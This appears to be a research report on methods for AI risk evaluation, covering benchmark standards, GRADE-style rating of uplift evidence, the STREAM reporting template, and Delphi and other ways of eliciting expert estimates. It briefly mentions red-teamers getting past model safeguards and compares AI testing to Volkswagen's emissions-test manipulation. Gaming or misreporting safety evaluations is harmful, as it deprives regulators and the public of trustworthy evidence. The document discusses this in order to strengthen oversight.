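The reports came out before STREAM, so these findings don't show that companies ignored it. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time, so others were probably worse. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, which gave them an interest in showing that it was useful. They reduced this problem by having two people score most evaluations separately and by letting the companies object before publication. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, so the exact counts are a poor guide to reports on current models.

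### Who is writing standards of conduct

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started with automated benchmarks. In January 2026, its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, on choosing and running benchmarks and on analysing and reporting the results. NIST asked for comments by the end of March, including on which practices were established and which were only emerging. The replies included the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from civil rights groups, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from researchers who study the reliability of AI agents. In July the international network was still citing the draft.

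NIST has since turned to other kinds of evaluation. In August it published a draft four-stage method that organisations can use to build their own assessments (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). On 24 November it opened *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a first draft on uplift studies, for comment until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that US federal agencies must now use for AI. The uplift draft matters most for biological risk, but NIST may still change it.

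The international network NAAIMES finished its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. It recommends that they first state why they are testing, define precisely what they want to measure, and justify their choice of benchmark. They should score every model's answers by the same criteria, but they may prompt each model differently if they want to find out the most it can do. They should also compare automated grading with human grading on a representative sample, and record every change they make to the procedure.

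The guidance doesn't cover red-teaming, AI agents, uplift studies or how to interpret results. The members have therefore agreed on much of how to run a benchmark, but not on what a score means for risk. Their agreement isn't independent support for NIST's draft, because the network built on that draft and NIST (2026) has said that the network's "preliminary consensus" reflects many of NIST's own efforts.

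Network members have also tested AI systems together three times. In November 2024, they ran a model on two software platforms and discussed how differences in method affected the results, according to Singapore AISI. The second exercise, published in February 2025, tested whether AI models follow safety rules in different languages. The third, published that July, tested agents on problems including data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The AI Office helped to run the cybersecurity tests. The United States isn't on UK AISI's list of participants. Joint tests are a useful check on written guidance because two teams may not notice that they understand an instruction differently until they get different scores.

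The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Reed and colleagues cite its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) for the idea that a model's score can rule out a risk if it is below that of human experts. This idea helps with interpreting test results, which the government network left out, but only for tests on which experts still outscore AI models.

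Formal standards are more general. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, whose members are national standards bodies, published two relevant standards in 2023. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks. Neither specifies how to test a model for dangerous biological skills. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have been writing standards to support the AI Act, but the Commission's 2023 request to them covered high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and not general-purpose models with systemic risk.

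### How GRADE rates evidence

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a widely used scheme in medicine for deciding how much weight evidence deserves. An international working group began developing it in 2000, and its users include the World Health Organization and Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical research.

GRADE rates the certainty of all the evidence on one outcome together, as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, while evidence from observational studies, in which researchers don't decide who gets the treatment, usually starts at low.

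Raters can then lower the rating for five reasons. Risk of bias means flaws in a study itself, such as many people dropping out. Inconsistency means studies disagree and nobody can explain why. Indirectness means the people, treatment or outcome differ from those in the question. Imprecision means there are too few data to estimate the effect precisely. Publication bias means unwelcome results may not have been published. Raters usually lower the rating by one level for each problem, or by two if it is very serious.

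Three things can also raise a rating, mainly for observational studies: a very large effect, an effect that grows with the dose, or likely biases that may have hidden an effect instead of creating one. In uplift research, an effect that grows with the dose might mean that better AI models produce more uplift in otherwise similar studies.

Rating the evidence is separate from deciding what to do. When a medical panel chooses between a strong and a conditional recommendation, it considers benefits, harms, costs and what patients value, as well as how certain the evidence is. Weak evidence usually leads to a conditional recommendation, but GRADE allows exceptions, including when the possible harm is catastrophic.

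### A worked example on biological uplift

Suppose a regulator asks whether a new AI model makes novices with internet access more likely to grow a dangerous virus in a laboratory. In this invented example, the evidence is a small trial, three benchmarks and a red-team report. In the trial, 12 of 60 people with the AI model succeeded at a practice task, compared with 6 of 60 with only the internet. The success rate was twice as high with the model, but the 95 per cent interval for that ratio runs from 0.8 to 5.0.

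A panel could rate the trial like this:

| Step | Judgement | Certainty after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Researchers assigned people to groups at random | High |
| Risk of bias | Assessors didn't know who had used AI, and few people dropped out | High |
| Inconsistency | There is no second trial to compare it with | High |
| Indirectness | Students grew a harmless virus, but the question is about attackers and a dangerous one | Moderate |
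| Imprecision | AI could have lowered success slightly or raised it fivefold | Low |
| Publication bias | The developer registered the trial in advance and published all the results | Low |

A stricter panel might take off two levels for imprecision and rate the evidence very low. A doubling could be large enough to raise the rating of an observational study, but it shouldn't here, because chance could explain the doubling.

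The benchmarks are harder to rate. The AI model beat experts on two and did worse on the third, but no novice took part. GRADE has no starting level for a test like this, so the experts rating the evidence would have to agree on one. They could treat the scores as medicine treats indirect measures, such as a drug's effect on cholesterol when the question is about heart attacks. The scores would then start at low, because the benchmarks didn't compare people with and without AI, and drop to very low for indirectness. Having three benchmarks doesn't help much, because they all measure the model's answers rather than what a novice does with them. The same scores could be rated much higher as evidence on a different question, such as whether the model has expert knowledge.

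In the red-team report, specialists got past the safeguards in 8 of 40 attempts. They didn't measure what novices could do in a laboratory, with or without AI, so the report also rates very low for the regulator's question.

The panel shouldn't average the three ratings, because adding weak evidence would then make a good trial look worse. The trial addresses the question most directly, so the panel can use its rating of low for the evidence as a whole. A low rating means that the true effect could be much larger or smaller than a doubling, not that the risk is low.

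The regulator could still act firmly on this evidence. A filter for dangerous virology questions might have few drawbacks and prevent a catastrophe, which would justify a strong recommendation. Banning the model would also block its ordinary uses, so the same evidence might support only a conditional recommendation.

### Whether the medical analogy holds

Evidence about a drug accumulates because the drug stays the same from one trial to the next, but AI developers may release a new model before the first trial is finished. If the regulator in the example asked about the next model, the panel would probably lower the trial's rating another level for indirectness, to very low. The developer could show that both models score alike on benchmarks, but the conclusion would then depend on weaker evidence. Most uplift research could therefore end up in the bottom two levels, where the rating would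 hardly distinguish a careful trial from a poor one.

Doctors can also count how many patients recover or die, while researchers running uplift trials have to use proxy tasks. Evidence about catastrophic misuse will therefore nearly always be indirect, even when researchers do their work well.

Weak evidence can also have opposite effects in medicine and AI. In medicine, it usually counts against a new drug, and patients keep their existing treatment. An AI company may plan to release its model unless someone proves it dangerous, so a low rating for the evidence of danger could become an excuse to release it. A panel should therefore also rate the evidence that the model is safe. In the example, the trial can't rule out that AI at least doubles novices' success, because the interval reaches 5.0.

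A defender of GRADE could accept all this and reply that it still makes people state why they distrust the evidence. Suppose one panel rates the trial low and another rates it very low. A larger trial could settle a disagreement about imprecision. But if the panels disagree about whether students resemble attackers, researchers should recruit different people, because a larger trial with students would waste money. Without the list of reasons, both panels might say only that the evidence is weak, and researchers wouldn't know which study to run next.

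This reply defends the five reasons well, but the four levels less well. Experts could start by recording a judgement on each reason, and add overall ratings once the evidence varies enough to make them useful. Even these judgements would require good reporting, because experts can't judge imprecision without an uncertainty range or indirectness without a description of the threat.

### When complete reporting hides a poor test

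STREAM measures how well a company describes its test. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can comply even if its evaluations are highly flawed, and they say nobody should use the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. A developer that sets an easy textbook quiz and discloses everything about it would score higher than one that runs a realistic test but keeps half the details private. If regulators or journalists ranked companies by that score, developers would have a reason to choose tests that are easy to describe.

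A full description can also distract readers from what a test measures. Scale AI developed DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, with NIST's AI centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's research lead wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from AI. The reported figures are for the models' own accuracy, about 50 per cent in general and 67 per cent for the best models. Even if Scale published all 600 questions, readers would not know how much a novice could achieve with the answers.

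Standards of conduct can create a similar bias. NAAIMES warns that automated grading pushes evaluators towards skills that a machine can easily score. The first detailed guidance from both NIST and the network covers automated benchmarks, so companies can most easily claim to follow recognised practice by using these benchmarks, which are weak indicators of real harm. Regulators should not prefer benchmarks to laboratory trials just because the trials lack a standard.

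Keeping separate scores for reporting and validity is the simplest way to stop a company from making up for a poor test by describing it well. A few items should be compulsory whatever the total score, including the sample question and the results that would have changed the company's mind. No report in Reed and colleagues' comparison included either. The sample question is needed because an expert can often tell from a single question whether a test resembles a real step in an attack.

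Outside bodies that confirm secret details should also say whether the test suits the threat. An institute could confirm that a company used 200 questions and 50 prompts without considering whether the questions were good.

Even a complete report of a good test can be false. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. Independent researchers found the excess emissions by measuring cars on the road, and a better reporting form would not have exposed them. The equivalent for AI is for outsiders to rerun some of a company's tests on the same version of the model, without telling the company in advance which ones, and to add a few questions the company has never seen.

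## Surveying experts on which methods to accept

Rerunning a company's test can show whether the company reported it honestly, but not whether the test suited the threat. Whether it did is partly a matter of judgement, so a regulator may want to ask many experts instead of relying on one adviser. It can send them a single questionnaire or run a Delphi process, in which experts answer the same questions in several anonymous rounds. Between rounds they see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own.

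### What earlier surveys asked

Three surveys of AI experts come close to the question of methods, though none of them asked which risk model is best.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey on what companies should do if they are trying to build AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. The survey went to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 (55.4 per cent) replied. They rated up to 50 statements in a median of 11 minutes. On average, 85.2 per cent agreed with each statement, and 98 per cent agreed with seven of them, including those on risk assessment before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and outside audits of AI models.

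The statement on risk assessment required only "extensive measures" to identify, analyse and evaluate risks. Team A and Team B could both have agreed with it. Schuett and colleagues suspect that such abstract wording raised agreement, but they didn't ask respondents for their reasons. Respondents proposed 50 more practices, including building realistic models of catastrophic risk. Participants at a related workshop said the lack of criteria for judging audits and capability tests was an obstacle to best practice. The survey therefore shows that by 2023 experts widely supported assessing risks, but it doesn't show how they thought companies should do it.

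*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed experts on whether particular measures would work. Of the 303 experts approached, 76 (25 per cent) rated 27 measures against four kinds of risk. Depending on the risk, between 70 and 91 per cent agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would reduce it. The figures were 70 to 86 per cent for risk assessment before release and 62 to 87 per cent for outside audits. Some experts pointed out that auditors have no standard methods of evaluation.

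Respondents had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. These assumptions make it easier to compare measures in principle, but they leave out the question of which method to use, because a company that assesses risk well must already be using a good one. The results look much like those of the 2023 survey but don't independently confirm them, because Uuk and colleagues cite that survey as a source for more than half of their measures, and Noemi Dreksler worked on both.

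The most recent of the three, and the only Delphi process, is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 risks. For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The highest level, catastrophic, included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming governments and companies carried on as before, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability above 10 per cent of causing a catastrophe within five years. Assuming they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, five remained above 10 per cent, including weapons and cyberattacks at 12 per cent.

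A regulator could use this ranking to decide which risks most need better methods. The probabilities are harder to use because two experts could give the same figure while one imagined a million deaths and the other a financial loss. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, and they caution that specialists often rate extreme outcomes as more likely than superforecasters do. They didn't ask about risk models or about which safeguards work, and they recommend a separate Delphi process on safeguards.

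### Writing statements and choosing a panel

A Delphi process on methods needs much narrower statements than these surveys used. Two people can agree that "developers should run uplift studies" even if one is thinking of ten novices writing plans and the other of 500 novices in a laboratory. A narrower statement would be: "Before claiming that a new AI model less than doubles novices' success at growing a virus, a developer should run a randomised trial with an internet-only group and at least 250 people per group." A panellist who rejects this can say which part they disagree with.

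The drawback of narrow questions is that they make the survey longer. One broad question may turn into ten, and busy experts may give up. Saeri and colleagues kept their risk categories broad partly for this reason. An organiser on a tight budget should cover fewer methods rather than make the statements vaguer.

The organiser can write all the statements or let panellists propose some in an open first round. Prepared statements save a round, but the 50 extra practices in the 2023 survey show how much a prepared list can miss. A small trial run is worthwhile either way. Saeri and colleagues asked six experts to think aloud while answering a draft. The experts objected that $10 billion was too low a threshold for a catastrophic loss, so the researchers raised it to $100 billion.

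A panel of specialists can tell whether a laboratory task resembles a real attack, but its members may share the same blind spots. A broader panel could include statisticians and aviation safety engineers, who might notice flaws that AI specialists take for granted, but more of its members would be voting on matters they know little about. To avoid this, Saeri and colleagues let experts rate the severity only of risks in their own field, which left 34 to 163 raters per risk. For methods, it is probably better to let everyone rate everything and report each field's ratings separately, because outsiders' criticism is one of the main reasons to include them.

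The organiser should decide how many places each field gets before considering any names. Inviting people gives more control over the balance, while an open call reaches experts the organiser doesn't know but may attract those most worried about AI.

### Deciding what counts as agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of panellists who accept a statement. The median, or middle rating, summarises the panel's overall view, and the interquartile range measures the spread of the middle half of the ratings.

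The RAND/UCLA method, which doctors developed to judge when a treatment is appropriate, uses both the median and the spread of experts' ratings. Panellists rate a treatment from 1 to 9, where 1 to 3 means inappropriate, 4 to 6 uncertain and 7 to 9 appropriate. The median decides the category unless the panel disagrees, in which case the treatment counts as uncertain. In a panel of nine, disagreement means at least three ratings from 1 to 3 and at least three from 7 to 9.

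Suppose two panels of nine rate the same test protocol on this scale. The divided panel gives it 2, 2, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9, while the close panel gives it 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8.

| Measure | Divided panel | Close panel |
|---|---|---|
| Share rating it 7 or higher | 67% | 67% |
| Median | 7 | 7 |
| Interquartile range | 5 (from 3 to 8) | 1 (from 6 to 7) |
| RAND/UCLA category | Uncertain | Appropriate |

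An organiser who reported only the share and the median would make the two panels look identical.

Raising the consensus threshold lets fewer statements through and can let a few people block one that nearly everyone accepts. Medical researchers have used Delphi processes for decades without settling on a threshold. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* covers 287 studies, 81 per cent of which measured consensus by percentage agreement. The usual cut-offs were 70, 75 or 80 per cent, but some studies counted only one point on the rating scale as agreement and others counted several. The review left out studies that didn't report a definition of consensus, so ordinary practice is probably looser.

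*Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, which brings together several earlier reviews, reports consensus thresholds from 20 to 100 per cent agreement in one review and 11 statistical definitions of consensus in another. The share of studies that fixed their definition in advance was 88.9 per cent in one review but only 43 to 47 per cent in three others. An organiser who picks the threshold after seeing the answers can choose whether to report a consensus. For example, 72 per cent agreement is a consensus at a threshold of 70 per cent but not at 75.

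Even a rule fixed in advance can be unclear. For their ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible, Saeri and colleagues required at least 90 per cent of answers to be within one point of the median. They also required a certain share to be exactly on the median, but this is given as more than 60 per cent in their methods section and more than 50 per cent in a supplement to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. An item with 55 per cent of answers on the median would meet the supplement's threshold but not the one in the methods section.

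A limit on rejections is a useful addition to an agreement threshold. *A comprehensive mobility discharge assessment framework for older adults transitioning from hospital-to-home*, a plan for a Delphi process, requires at least 70 per cent of experts to rate an item 7 or higher and no more than 15 per cent to rate it 3 or lower. The second condition distinguishes firm opposition from mild doubt. For AI methods, an organiser could combine a similar limit with a 75 per cent threshold and publish both before the first round.

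### Running the rounds

In the first round, panellists rate each statement and give their reasons. Requiring a reason for every rating takes time, so the organiser might require one only for rejections. In *Global expert consensus on the importance of secondary stroke prevention*, experts had to explain any disagreement. They also stated separately whether they agreed with a statement and whether the evidence for it was robust. Separating the two questions would work well for AI, where someone might accept a benchmark as the best available test but consider the evidence for it weak.

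Panellists also need a "don't know" option. In the 2023 survey, 25.5 per cent chose it for a statement about enterprise risk management, perhaps because they didn't know the term. The organiser must decide beforehand how to count "don't know" answers. If 30 people accept a statement, 10 reject it and 10 don't know, then 75 per cent of those with an opinion accept it, but 60 per cent of the whole panel do.

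The organiser then sends the experts the results without names. Full comments preserve each argument, but few people will read hundreds of them. A summary is quicker to read but may leave out an important objection. Saeri and colleagues gave experts charts of the ratings, the original comments, and summaries, some written by an AI model. Someone who disagrees with the majority should check that any summaries are fair.

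In the second round, the organiser can ask experts to rate every statement again or only the doubtful ones. In *Effective components of integrated motivational interviewing and cognitive behavioural therapy*, every item went into round two regardless of its first score. In *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults*, only statements with 70 to 85 per cent agreement went back. The second approach saves time, but a panel on AI methods should reconsider everything at least once, because a good objection raised in round one may be new to most members.

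Health researchers commonly use three to five rounds, according to *Establishing Internationally Accepted Conceptual and Operational Definitions of Social Prescribing*. The organiser could instead continue until the answers stop changing, but fixing the number in advance prevents anyone from adding rounds until they get the answer they want.

A statement can reach consensus because its opponents drop out. If 28 of 40 panellists accept a statement, it falls short of a 75 per cent threshold. If four opponents then leave, it passes with 28 of 36 votes (78 per cent), although nobody has changed their mind. In *Expert Consensus on the Nutrition Care Process in Guatemalan Hospitals*, the panel went from 16 people to 11 and then 12, so a 70 per cent threshold meant 12 votes, then eight, then nine. The organiser should report counts as well as percentages, and compare the first-round answers of those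 who left with those of the people who stayed.

The final report should include the statements that failed and the reasons people gave for rejecting them. A regulator can then commission research where the dispute is about facts, or invite the two sides to a workshop. The report should also word its findings as experts' judgements. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the 2026 study, states in a headline that 18 of 24 risk areas "carry" at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophe. The sentence below it correctly attributes this to experts' judgement, but anyone who quoted only the headline would present an opinion as a measurement.

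### When the specialists dissent

Suppose 40 panellists vote on a protocol for biological uplift trials. Thirty accept it, which meets the 75 per cent threshold that the organiser set in advance. The organiser then separates the votes by field:

| Group | Accept | Reject | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity specialists | 0 | 8 | 0% |
| Everyone else | 30 | 2 | 94% |
| Whole panel | 30 | 10 | 75% |

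All eight of the panel's biosecurity specialists have rejected a biosecurity protocol, as have two of the other 32 panellists. If the ten rejections had fallen on panellists at random, all eight specialists would be among them only about once in 1.7 million times. Comparisons between groups this small normally call for caution. *Towards a standardised definition of full-time culture*, a plan for a Delphi process with 20 panellists, rules out meaningful comparisons between subgroups. If five of the eight specialists had accepted the protocol, compared with 25 of the other 32, the gap could easily have been chance.

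The table doesn't show who is right. The specialists may know that the harmless virus in the protocol is so easy to grow that novices need no help with it. If so, the trial would miss real uplift. Or they may work in the same laboratory and prefer their own protocol. The other panellists may have looked mainly at the statistics, which could be sound.

The organiser should share the specialists' reasons, and any evidence for them, with the whole panel in the next round, rather than announce a consensus or give the specialists an automatic veto. It would also help to split the statement into one about the statistical design and one about the choice of virus, because the panel may agree on the first. If the specialists object to the virus, the organiser can ask them to suggest a more suitable one and put the revised protocol to a vote. Because eight specialists is a small group, the organiser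 should also recruit more from other institutions. If the specialists still disagree with the rest of the panel, the organiser should tell the regulator that the panel accepted the protocol over the objections of all its biosecurity specialists.

The organiser could make this easier to handle by setting a rule in advance that requires a majority of the relevant specialists as well as 75 per cent of the whole panel. The organiser should also choose the groups before the vote, because someone who tries enough ways of dividing a panel can nearly always find a group that dissents. A 15 per cent limit on rejections would also have stopped the protocol, provided the ten opponents gave it very low ratings.

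Reporting results by group can compromise panellists' anonymity. If the organiser publishes the panel's names and fields, anyone can see how all eight specialists voted. Schuett and colleagues withheld demographic data and written answers to protect respondents. A Delphi organiser could publish the fields without the names, or warn panellists at the start that readers might work out their votes.

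### Signs of a biased panel

The way a panel is selected can bias its results. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their list probably favoured experts they knew. It is a warning sign if most panellists have worked with the organiser or come from a few institutions. When panellists join by different routes, the organiser can compare the groups' answers. If volunteers are much more worried than invited experts, the result depends on how the organiser recruited.

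Comparing the people invited with the people who answered shows whether non-response has skewed a survey's sample. Uuk and colleagues published figures for both groups, which imply that about 12 per cent of the industry experts replied, compared with 27 per cent of academics and 29 per cent of people from non-profits. At least 91 per cent of respondents considered each measure technically feasible, but only about six of the 76 worked in industry, where people know most about feasibility. All 76 could also rate measures against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, although only about 12 specialised in them.

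Readers should check whether a study's sponsor has an interest in the answers and a chance to influence the questions. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the 2026 study and reviewed its design, and two co-authors outside the core team list the bank as their affiliation. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank didn't influence the data or the analysis, and nothing in the results suggests otherwise. On a panel, a sign of influence would be votes that follow the interests of panellists' employers or funders. These effects can be hard to predict. In the 2023 survey, for example, people from AI companies supported the proposed duties for those companies more strongly than academics did.

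When a panel judges methods, a member's stake in one of them may be a bigger conflict of interest than money. Krystal Jackson, who has proposed Bayesian networks for AI risk, and Malcolm Murray, who led the work on scenario-based simulation, both co-authored the 2026 study, and many of the co-authors were also panellists. That is reasonable in a survey about risks, but in a Delphi process on risk models, inventors could be voting on their own work. They should explain their methods to the panel and let others vote on them. If the field is too small for that, the organiser can report the result with and without the inventors' votes.

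Shared training is harder to detect because it can produce agreement even when no panellist has a conflict of interest. Panellists who give the same reason in similar words and cite the same few papers may be repeating one opinion. Schuett and colleagues suggest that future surveys include people from safety engineering and from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. If agreement falls sharply when these people join, the earlier consensus depended partly on a common background.

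Anonymity protects panellists from pressure by senior colleagues, but they can still feel pressure to move towards the group's median. This pressure shows when ratings move towards the median although nobody has offered a new argument. The organiser can check for it by asking everyone who changes a rating to name the argument that persuaded them. The organiser can also show half the panel only the reasons for the ratings, and the other half both the reasons and the ratings. If the half that sees the ratings converges much more, panellists are probably being swayed by the ratings themselves.

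### Whether a vote can make a method valid

A sceptic can object that even a fair panel's vote proves nothing. If a protocol fails to measure uplift, expert approval won't fix it. Experts can also make the same mistake, as they did when they overestimated how many novices would succeed in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial.

The objection is correct, and it limits what a regulator should put to a vote. Whether a benchmark predicts uplift is a factual question, so researchers should test it if they can. A panel is more useful for matters of convention, such as how much uncertainty is tolerable. Many factual questions can't wait, because the AI Office has to judge companies' reports before the necessary studies exist. For these, a panel's view is a provisional summary of the evidence.

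Under the German scale, authorities must weigh experts' arguments, not just count votes, to decide what is state of the art. The reasons that a Delphi process collects may therefore help them more than the percentages of experts who agree.

For each method it accepts, the panel should record what would change its mind. For example, it might accept a benchmark for screening but agree to withdraw its approval if two good trials find large uplift from AI models that score low on it.

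## Asking experts for the numbers in a risk model

Experts who have accepted a risk model still have to put numbers in it, and they can disagree about those as much as they did about the method. In an earlier study led by Malcolm Murray, two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated an attacker's chance of developing working malware with help from AI models of increasing ability. Both panels had the same questions, benchmark tasks and starting point, a 25 per cent chance without AI. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) puts the average gap between the two panels at 16.6 percentage points. When a risk model multiplies the probabilities of several attack steps, gaps of that size can change the final estimate severalfold.

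Part of such a gap depends on who sits on each panel. The wording of the questions and the rule for combining the answers also affect the result, so experts have to agree on these too before anyone sees an estimate.

### Four questions about each number

Murray and colleagues collected human estimates for their ransomware scenario with the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first studies the questions and answers them alone. The experts then discuss their answers and reasons. In this study, superforecasters led the discussion online. Each expert then makes a second, final estimate alone, and the organiser combines these mathematically. Experts can question each other directly, which an anonymous Delphi process doesn't allow, but a confident speaker may sway the others.

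For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Two experts might both put a gang's chance of getting into a firm's network at 65 per cent, with a range from 40 to 80, but one might be 90 per cent confident in that range and the other only 50 per cent. Without the confidence level, they would look equally certain. Murray and colleagues cite research suggesting that experts misjudge their uncertainty less when they choose the confidence level themselves.

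The organiser then fits a probability distribution to each expert's answers, because experts tend to give the most likely value as their best guess, while the risk model needs the average. For example, if the fitted range for the number of criminal groups runs from 50 to 250 and the best guess is 60, the formula from the scenario-based method gives an average of 90. Multiplying the best guesses together would therefore underestimate the damage.

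### From benchmark tasks to probabilities

For each benchmark task, the ransomware panel estimated each step's chance of success if that task were the hardest the AI model could solve. It used five tasks from Cybench and five from BountyBench. The time the fastest human team needed to solve a Cybench task is a rough measure of its difficulty. In the malware study, the panels' estimates ranged from 27 to 34 per cent for the easiest task and from 38 to 82 per cent for the hardest. The panels agreed that a more capable AI model would help more, but disagreed on how much more.

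The modellers then have to place a real AI model on this scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 20 of the 37 Cybench tasks that its developer ran. Murray and colleagues counted the five missing tasks as failures and assumed that the 20 successes were the 20 easiest tasks, the last of which had taken the fastest human team 45 minutes. But the human panel had given estimates for only five tasks, and the hardest of these under 45 minutes had taken 11 minutes. The modellers used the estimates for that task, so their figure for the best AI of the time described a weaker model.

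AI models also solve some hard tasks while failing easier ones, which the scale doesn't allow for. One of OpenAI's coding agents solved five BountyBench tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. The modellers' conversion rule treated it as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The experts were judging that hypothetical AI system, so their estimates can be wrong for the real one even if they reasoned well.

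The work is also tedious. With ten quantities and five tasks for each, an expert gives 200 answers per round, plus reasons. Murray and colleagues shortened the list by skipping any step that already succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time without AI. Still, only nine of the 43 experts they approached accepted. Experts willing to do this much work may differ from those who decline, and a group of nine is too small to show how they differ.

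### Combining 1, 5 and 40 per cent

Suppose three experts put the chance that an attack succeeds at 1, 5 and 40 per cent. Their arithmetic mean is 15.3 per cent and their median is 5 per cent. A third rule averages the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The three experts' odds are 1/99, 5/95 and 40/60. The geometric mean is the cube root of their product:

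(1/99 × 5/95 × 40/60)^(1/3) ≈ 0.071

Odds of 0.071 correspond to a probability of 0.071 ÷ 1.071, or 6.6 per cent. If there are 1,000 attempts a year and each success costs $2 million, the same expert estimates give expected annual damage of $307 million under the first rule, $100 million under the second and $132 million under the third.

The rules also react differently when one expert gives a more extreme answer:

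| Rule | 1%, 5%, 40% | Highest becomes 80% | Lowest becomes 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 15.3% | 28.7% | 15.0% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.6% | 11.4% | 1.5% |

The arithmetic mean is defensible when any of the experts might be right and nobody knows which. If a regulator gives each of the three a one-third chance of being right, the overall probability is 15.3 per cent. The mean also keeps a minority's warning in the estimate, which is useful when the harm would be severe, but one careless high answer can dominate the result.

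The median protects against careless answers and exaggeration meant to move the result. It is a good choice when the organiser suspects that some panellists misread the question. But the median would be the same if the third expert had said 6 per cent instead of 40, so using it can mean ignoring the one panellist who has noticed a real danger.

Averaging the odds makes more sense when experts have different pieces of evidence and each has judged their own piece well. It treats the step from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent as a large change, which it is for rare events. It also gives the same result whether the organiser combines the estimates before or after the experts update on new evidence. If a test result triples every expert's odds, the combined estimate rises from 6.6 to 17.5 per cent either way. With the arithmetic mean, combining first gives 35 per cent and updating first gives 28. However,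 a single expert who answers zero forces the combined odds to zero, so the organiser has to set a minimum permitted answer, and that choice can determine the result.

Murray and colleagues' simulation gives every expert the same chance of supplying the values in each run, which amounts to taking an arithmetic average of the experts' damage estimates. For the human panel, the average damage with AI was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results, so a small share of very high outcomes raised the reported average far above the median. The average is the right measure of expected damage, but readers should also see the median.

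The discussion stage is for finding out whether the expert who said 40 per cent knows something the others don't, which no formula can settle. The organiser should publish the individual estimates so that others can combine them using a different rule.

### Weighting experts by their record

All three rules treat the experts as equally good. The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in a 1991 book, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the organiser knows and they don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The true answer should have a 5 per cent chance of being below the low value, a 5 per cent chance of being above the high value, and an equal chance of being above or below the middle value. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert would have about one true answer below the low value, nine between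 the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value.

The expert's calibration score is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed if the expert's stated probabilities were accurate. An expert who matches the expected pattern exactly scores 1. If the ranges miss six answers instead of two, with three on each side and the rest evenly split, the score falls to about 0.10. If they miss 12, split just as evenly, it falls to about one in 700,000. The organiser weights each expert by this score multiplied by a second one that rewards narrow ranges, but gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a minimum. The second score usually varies much less than the first, so experts gain little from narrow ranges that miss the true answers.

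The weights can change the average a great deal. If the experts who said 1, 5 and 40 per cent had weights of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, the weighted average would be 5.7 per cent. With the weights reversed, it would be 29.1 per cent.

Performance weighting is defensible only if skill on the test questions carries over to the real ones. For AI risk, an organiser could base the test questions on a trial that has finished but has not been published. Parry and colleagues did something close to this with the laboratory trial of 153 novices. They scored their 77 respondents on 12 questions about its results. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, and included none of the 17 virologists. Their median probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for all respondents. The difference is modest. Predicting how novices will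 do in a laboratory may also take different skills from predicting an attack.

Combining forecasts has better evidence behind it than any particular way of weighting them. In *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021), 562 volunteers answered 61 questions about outbreaks over 15 months, and the combined forecasts beat every individual's. In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, the median forecast of experts and non-experts together did better than that of either group alone. But the combined 90 per cent ranges for case numbers contained the true number only 69 per cent of the time, so they were too narrow. These forecasters could learn from new case counts as the outbreaks developed, while nobody gets regular feedback on forecasts of AI-enabled catastrophes.

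### Nine human experts and five simulated ones

Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds for the eight scenarios that the human panel didn't cover. They also ran this simulated panel on the ransomware scenario, so the two panels can be compared directly.

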